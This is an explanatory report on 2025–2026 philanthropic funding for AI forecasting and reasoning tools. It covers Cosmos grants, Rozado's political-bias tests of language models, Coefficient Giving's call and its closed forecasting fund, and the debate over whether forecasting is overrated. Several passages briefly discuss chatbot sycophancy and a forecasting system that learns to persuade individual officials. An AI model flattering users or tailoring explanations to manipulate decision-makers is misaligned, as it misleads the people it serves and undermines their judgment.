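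One highlighted project, Priori, may soon provide such a measure. It shows the choices hidden in an AI's answer, such as its tone and assumed values, and lets the user adjust them. Its builder is studying the tool's effect on users' autonomy with another grantee, Cathy Fang, who led a randomized trial of how chatbots affect wellbeing. DeliberationBench ran a large experiment on people, but it tested existing chatbots instead of a new tool.

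Cosmos has not published how many grantees finished a prototype within 90 days, how many prototypes still work, or how many people use them. Readers can't answer these questions from highlighted projects, since a funder with more than a hundred projects will have some successes to show even if most fail. Cosmos also has an unusually good way to estimate its counterfactual impact, because hundreds of people applied in each of the first two rounds and some must have narrowly missed getting a grant. Surveying those applicants and the grantees a year later about what they had built would cost little.

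### ACX Grants and political bias in AI

David Rozado, who studies political bias in language models at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, worked with a student on one of the first Cosmos and FIRE projects. He also won a larger award from ACX Grants, a program run by Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists $50,000 for his work, one of 42 grants from 654 applications. Alexander wanted to know how anyone could trust an AI to summarize research on the minimum wage, or one day to do that research, if it might share its makers' politics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his studies of superforecasters, is helping with Rozado's work.

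Rozado's proposal, Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, starts from the problem that neutrality and truth can conflict. An AI that treats a flat Earth and a round one evenly is neutral and wrong. He therefore wants to measure two things separately: how much a model favors one side, and its epistemic integrity, meaning how fairly and accurately it handles evidence. He combines them as

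ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

with integrity between 0 and 1. A model with a preference of 0.6 has a bias of 0.3 if its integrity is 0.5, but only 0.06 if its integrity is 0.9. The idea is that leaning to one side isn't bias if the evidence leads there. The formula works less well for a model that is careful about most subjects and careless about one. Its high average integrity would make the bias on that subject look small.

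The experiments so far use a simpler idea, the turnabout test, which changes only the political cues in the material, like the party-swapping tests in Forethought's newsletter. Rozado reports results for 30 models. Some tests used material that had little to do with politics, such as a mathematical proof or a CV, and varied only the politics of the person behind it. The models slightly favored left-leaning people, and more capable models did so less. Other tests used political evidence, such as data on whether a policy worked. In these, the models leaned further left, and the lean was no smaller in more capable models.

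The second result is more worrying but harder to interpret. The author's politics can't affect whether a proof is correct, so any difference there is a mistake. But a study's conclusion can reasonably affect how much a reader trusts it. Most doctors would look harder for errors in a study that found smoking harmless than in one with the same design that found it harmful. Some of the models' asymmetry might reflect earlier research rather than bias, and separating the two would require cases where the earlier evidence is evenly balanced.

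Instructions to be centrist, to be rigorous or to ignore political cues all reduced the bias, as did more reasoning, but none removed it. A July 2025 executive order required the AI systems that the American government buys to be neutral and truth-seeking. Rozado points out that the order didn't specify how to measure either, and his tests could provide a way. The Ripon Forum article favors public rankings but warns governments against trying to "regulate truth", so free-speech advocates may not welcome government use of the tests.

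Rozado submitted a paper on the results to NeurIPS 2026. He plans to give the same tests to people once an ethics board approves. If people turn out to be more partisan than the models, even a somewhat biased AI could make its users' judgments fairer, provided they listen when it disagrees with them.

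## 2026: Coefficient Giving's call and the closing of its forecasting fund

In late 2025, around the time it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy announced a call for projects on AI for forecasting and AI for sound reasoning. Typical awards would be $100,000 to $1 million. A $10,000 grant, by comparison, can pay for a prototype but not for a year of a research team's time. The forecasting team planned to give $8 million to $10 million in total, which could have funded 8 to 100 projects.

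Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto, who had started the forecasting program in 2024, wrote most of the call. Lukas Finnveden and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had made the case for reasoning tools in 2024, also contributed, Finnveden with substantial input and Cotton-Barratt with comments. While the call was open, Coefficient Giving expected it to take up most of the team's grantmaking time.

### Two areas, one of them clearer

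In forecasting, the team wanted AI systems that could answer the kinds of questions found on public forecasting platforms. It also wanted tools for the work around a forecast, including one for scenario planning. A user would describe a future and some conditions it should meet, and the tool would suggest events that could lead there. The tool might also play the scenario out as a wargame, though the team wasn't sure current AI could keep such a game coherent.

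Another tool would break a vague question into parts that forecasters can answer. Forecasters can't estimate the odds of an engineered pandemic from past cases, because there are practically none. But they could estimate how many DNA suppliers will screen their orders next year, or how far the price of DNA synthesis will fall, and be scored once the answers are known. The team considered this step critical for catastrophic risks, where direct feedback is rare or slow.

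For sound reasoning, the team listed tools such as fact-checkers but wrote more about tests of AI models. One test would check whether a model can explain its own output. Suppose a model advises against a loan and cites the applicant's low income. The tester raises the income and asks again. If the advice stays the same, income was probably not the real reason. Other tests would look for logical errors, such as rating "a war and an oil shock" as more likely than "a war". Others would measure how much better informed people are after talking to a model.

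Coefficient Giving was more confident in its vision for forecasting than in its vision for sound reasoning, and expected to fund more forecasting projects, though it warned that this could change. The text of the call suggests that this was because progress in forecasting was easier to measure. Forecasting had an agreed score, several public benchmarks, and a trend of accuracy rising with training compute, but these didn't show that progress needed grants. Sound reasoning was a list of separate virtues, each needing its own test, and the team said it wouldn't be surprised if some of the best proposals were for things it hadn't listed.

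### What applicants had to show

In the first stage, applicants described their project in up to 300 words and were advised to spend no more than four hours on the form. The team would then judge how likely the project was to succeed and how much it could affect high-stakes decisions. It used "high-stakes" to mean decisions with a sizable effect on many people, such as those of lawmakers writing AI rules or executives at AI and biotech companies.

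The team considered a project more likely to succeed if its applicants had relevant experience, such as a background in machine learning, a record as a forecaster, or an app that had found a large user base. For impact, the team looked for four things: a clear account of how the project would improve forecasting or reasoning, an advantage over what the industry already did, experience with high-stakes decision-makers or evidence that they wanted the product, and a link to global catastrophic risks. Proposals didn't need all four, and the team described the last two as the least necessary.

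That made the call more open. The team hoped to hear from weather forecasters and people who run fact-checking sites, and it argued that the principles of good forecasting carry over from one subject to another. It expected only a minority of projects to deal directly with catastrophic risks. Still, only the criterion about decision-makers tested whether anybody important would use the result. A proposal could do well on the other criteria and produce an accurate forecaster that no minister used, and lack of use had been the field's usual weakness.

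The team also preferred nonprofits and set a higher bar for companies and individuals. This fits the aim of paying for what the market won't supply. It also made funding harder to get for many of the people building the best AI forecasters, because they worked at companies.

### Could the grants speed up AI?

Coefficient Giving thought its grants might advance AI in general by producing useful training data or by giving developers a new benchmark to improve on. Its main replies to this concern were that the grants were modest, focused on downstream tasks and set limits on agentic and deceptive abilities.

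The point about modest sums applies better to tools than to benchmarks. Elsewhere in the call, the team hoped that public evaluations would start a "race to the top" among AI developers, and it favored tests with an accessible website and regular updates. In such a race, the companies do most of the spending. A $300,000 test could lead three companies to assign ten engineers each to the problem, and the size of the grant would then be a poor guide to the size of the effect. The effect is probably good if the companies compete on calibration or consistency, but a funder that relies on this leverage to increase the benefits also has to consider that it can increase the harms.

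"Downstream tasks" describes a fact-checker that runs on an existing model reasonably well, but it poorly describes another item on the list, large sets of automatically generated forecasting questions. The team wanted these partly because they would probably improve the training of AI forecasters. Events settle each question, so nobody has to write the answers, and this provides the kind of plentiful feedback that Wei Dai linked to AI's superhuman abilities. A model trained this way might get better at judging many kinds of situations, including ones unrelated to helping people decide.

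The limits on agentic and deceptive abilities are also harder to apply than they sound. Although a forecasting system only answers questions, better forecasting improves planning, because an agent has to predict what each possible action would lead to. The team also wanted AI to explain forecasts in ways tailored to decision-makers with different backgrounds and "idiosyncrasies", but a system that learns which explanation works best on each official is learning to persuade. A grantmaker could reduce this risk by scoring explanations on whether readers' own forecasts become more accurate, with no credit for agreement.

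Even so, the objection is fairly weak for a program of this size. Most of the long-run improvement in AI forecasting comes from better general models, and a few million dollars of forecasting grants probably does little to speed up their development. But the same evidence also weakens the case for the grants in other ways.

### Would companies build it anyway?

Coefficient Giving answered that subtle errors and sycophancy would persist because they don't hurt sales. This is a good reason to fund work on sound reasoning, but a much weaker one to fund forecasting, where the team expected to fund more projects. Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, so inaccuracy there isn't a subtle error. Traders will pay for small gains in accuracy, and AI companies can advertise a high benchmark ranking. By July 2026, companies' systems were already forecasting about as well as superforecasters.

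General chatbots are also a source of competition. A commenter on *Scorable Functions*, a proposal for publishing forecasts as small programs, had lost some enthusiasm for the idea within a year and now guessed that people would instead ask a language model for a forecast when they needed one. This may happen sooner for some subjects than for others. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) suggests that general models might improve without becoming reliable at forecasting scientific results, so a grant for that work could be easier to defend than one for forecasting elections.

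The argument about sycophancy has held up better. DeliberationBench suggested that companies can't rely on user ratings to reveal this sort of problem. But measuring sycophancy doesn't remove the incentive for it, and according to the call, researchers had already written a fair amount about the subject. Another measurement would matter mainly if customers saw the scores and cared about them, which is a reason to publish the results and update them regularly, as the team preferred.

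Coefficient Giving asked applicants how their approach differed from the current industry standard, but a project lasting up to two years also has to outperform whatever companies release before it ends.

The two objections partly cancel out, because if a company would have released the same tool a few months later, the grant can't have accelerated AI much or helped much. Acceleration is a serious worry only where the grant makes a real difference. Of the team's ideas, tests of sycophancy, consistency and explanation hold up best against both objections, along with tools that connect forecasts to decisions, and another accurate forecaster holds up worst. The team did want the connecting tools, but it planned more projects in forecasting, where companies were moving fastest, than in sound reasoning.

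### The fund closes

The team had promised to accept proposals until at least January 30, 2026, and accepted them until February 6. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than planned.

The forecasting fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, which supports work on the risks of advanced AI.

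Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published which proposals from the call it funded, how many it funded, or how much they received. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the call favored forecasting over sound reasoning, as the team had expected. Coefficient Giving has also given no public reason for closing the fund.

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated March 12, Alexander Berger reported that the organization had directed more than $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, and that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. Its giving to technical AI safety had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Unlike the forecasting call, its call for organizations that help people into high-impact careers drew so many good applications that Coefficient Giving funded far more than it had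 planned, about $13 million for 28 organizations.

Berger didn't mention the closing in his letter, but he wrote that new AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or domain experts had predicted, and that people who expected advanced AI soon had been more accurate than he had. This could be a reason to spend less on superforecasters, or equally a reason to spend more on finding out whose forecasts to trust. Berger also described grantmakers' time as scarce, and a two-person team would need a lot of it to read a hundred applications. Any of these could have contributed to the closing, but this is guesswork.

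Nuño Sempere, who co-founded the forecasting group Sentinel, discussed the program's end in his newsletter on April 17 (Sempere, 2026, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*). He reserved that part for paying subscribers and said publicly only that he felt freer to speak because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed.

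A forecasting team with its own budget mostly compares forecasting projects with one another. Under an AI fund, the same project probably has to compete with research on controlling AI systems, so an applicant will need to explain why a forecast would reduce the danger from AI more than that research would. This standard is harder to meet, but it is fair if the grant is meant to improve safety.

Coefficient Giving's future funding for sound reasoning tools is less certain, because its closing notice mentions only forecasting grants. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted on March 19 by a research center at the University of Washington, lists AI for epistemics as a subject of another Coefficient Giving call. But that call funds fellowships, courses, conferences and similar programs, so it could train people to build reasoning tools without paying for the tools themselves.

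### "Forecasting is way overrated"

Soon after the fund closed, a former number one forecaster on the prediction market Manifold published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The author estimated that donors connected to effective altruism had put nearly $100 million into forecasting with no tangible results. Charities, by comparison, could show that they had gotten hens out of cages and prevented malaria deaths. The $100 million figure is rough and includes investments in companies such as Manifold, but even half of it would be a lot of money when it is hard to name decisions that forecasting has improved.

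The author's explanation was that forecasting is a solution looking for a problem. Enthusiasts ask how forecasting could improve decisions, as blockchain enthusiasts asked what blockchain could be used for, when they should start with a problem and look for whatever solves it. The author also argued that donors' spending suggests they don't value forecasts that highly. If forecasts were so valuable, donors would mostly pay for forecasts on important questions. Instead they have paid for platforms and tools, while Kalshi and Polymarket, two commercial prediction markets, have each raised billions of dollars from investors.

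According to the post, funding continued because forecasting had become part of the culture of effective altruism. The author wrote that forecasting is fun, rewards people for being right when others are wrong, and lets them feel productive while moving a prediction market from 57% to 53%. The author accepted that a funder may make risky bets in the hope of a rare big success, but argued that the funder must then stop when the success doesn't come.

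Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the fullest reply, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models, and the institute had advised senior American national security officials, though most of the details are confidential. His one public example was a tournament on existential risks, in which participants predicted that AI would soon reach the maximum score on most existing benchmarks. The results also suggested that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy later issued a call for better benchmarks and told the institute that the tournament had played a role.

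That is a real decision, and it is easy to follow how the forecast led to it, but the decision-maker was the institute's largest known funder. The confidential cases may be much stronger. Rosenberg said the institute had shown them to its funders and let them assess the impact. That is better than nothing, but everyone else has to take the impact on trust. It would help his argument a lot if an independent reviewer could read the files and publish a verdict without the details.

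He also argued that the critic was wrong to compare forecasting research with bed nets, whose effects researchers can count. Forecasting research is more like think tanks and organizations that publish data, whose effects researchers usually can't count. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that forecasting research is good value, and Rosenberg admitted that most attempts to evaluate such organizations had disappointed him.

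Other readers thought the defense depended heavily on AI. One wrote that Rosenberg's reply was mostly empty without the arguments about AI, so forecasting should compete for money with the rest of AI safety. Rosenberg largely agreed. He wrote that most of the institute's funding had gone to work on AI or on automating forecasts, and that comparing it with other AI grants seemed broadly correct. Coefficient Giving had just adopted roughly this arrangement.

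Influence can also be harmful. A commenter on Rosenberg's reply noted that superforecasters in the same tournament had given AI only a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and called this figure ludicrous. The commenter argued that if AI companies had listened to such forecasters, their safety policies might have become worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts had so far tended to agree. This answers the specific objection, but he also said that both groups had often underestimated AI's progress, which is a serious weakness in forecasts meant to prepare people for it.

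A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, suggested estimating the benefit of forecasts from the share of spending they inform and how much they improve it. She wrote that organizations interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, though most won't do anything substantive with them. If forecasts inform 1% of that $100 billion and make that part 1% more valuable, the gain is $10 million a year. If both figures are 0.1%, the gain is only $100,000. The critic had some justification for distrusting calculations that multiply a small percentage by a huge sum, since nobody has measured either percentage. But an organization could measure the first one fairly easily by recording which of its budget decisions used a forecast.

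On LessWrong, readers of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* offered other defenses of forecasting. One recalled that prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning the 2016 election, and credited prediction markets with the more sensible odds that outlets publish now. Another reader asked whether donors' money added much to what these markets would have achieved anyway, which weakens the point as a case for charitable funding. A third compared forecasting to steam engines and light bulbs, which failed for decades before they succeeded. Some inventions do follow that pattern, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any failure.

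A reader who runs yearly surveys in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress commented that setting up the 2026 survey took about 18 hours of the reader's own time and perhaps 20 to 60 hours of other people's. Even for that amount of work, the reader called the decision to run it borderline, and was more excited about long, detailed work on how AI might develop than about collecting probabilities.

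The critic seems right that grantees should have to show results, and that few results are public. The case against AI forecasting tools is weaker than the case against human forecasting platforms, because the platforms received most of the disputed money. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. AI could also let officials add confidential documents, and could answer the hundreds of "what if" questions that would bore a human expert. This would remove the excuse that nobody has time to ask, but it would not make anyone want the answers. The 2026 call treated evidence of demand from decision-makers as optional, so it was open to the same criticism of starting from the solution.

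### Who still pays

Apart from Coefficient Giving's call, funders have set aside little money specifically for reasoning tools. The other pools announced in 2025 and 2026 with published totals are the Cosmos and FIRE program, FLF's prizes and Mozilla's call on democracy. Together they come to about $2.2 million, some of which is already spent. Foresight Institute also funds this work but gives no total.

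In 2026, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, a new source of grants for technical AI safety and AI governance. The fund lists forecasting among the areas that support this work. It will usually give less than $150,000, expects grants above $300,000 to be rare, and promises quarterly reports on what it funded and why. If it publishes them, outsiders will know much more about its choices than they do about the results of Coefficient Giving's 2026 call.

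But the fund, which hopes to raise much more, started with only about $1 million, enough for roughly seven grants of $150,000 across all its subjects. If forecasting got a tenth of that, it would get $100,000, the smallest typical award in Coefficient Giving's call. The fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers will direct up to three quarters of their remaining balance themselves and leave the rest for the new fund's first grants. The LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth almost $35 million in total, or an average of about $43,000 each.

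| Funding | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants, 2025 | $157 million | Research on making AI systems safe |
| The UK's alignment grants | £27 million (roughly $36 million) | Getting AI systems to do what people intend |
| Multi-agent safety call | $10 million | Dangers that arise when many AI systems interact |
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 call, as planned | $8–10 million | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning |
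| Transformative AI Fund, at launch | About $1 million | AI safety, governance and supporting fields, including forecasting |

Coefficient Giving's planned call would have been about as large as the multi-agent safety call and roughly a quarter the size of the UK's alignment grants. It would have equaled 5% to 6% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. Reasoning tools were therefore a minor part of safety funding even before the fund closed, and the remaining programs are smaller still.

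This may not last. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, much of it at first for making the arrival of advanced AI go well. EA Funds therefore expects a shortage of organizations that can use the money soon, and wants to help people start them now. An incubator called Surplus is also backing new organizations, and the first category of project named for it in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* is AI for epistemics and coordination. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders too, but its *Project Tailwind* seeks ambitious AI safety initiatives, so a team with a reasoning tool would have to argue that its tool is one.

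For now, funding is scarcest for projects that are past the prototype stage but are not yet established organizations. A builder with an idea can apply to Cosmos for $10,000 or to Foresight for up to $100,000. But a team that wants $500,000 to test for a year whether its tool improves officials' decisions in a government department no longer has an open call meant for such work.
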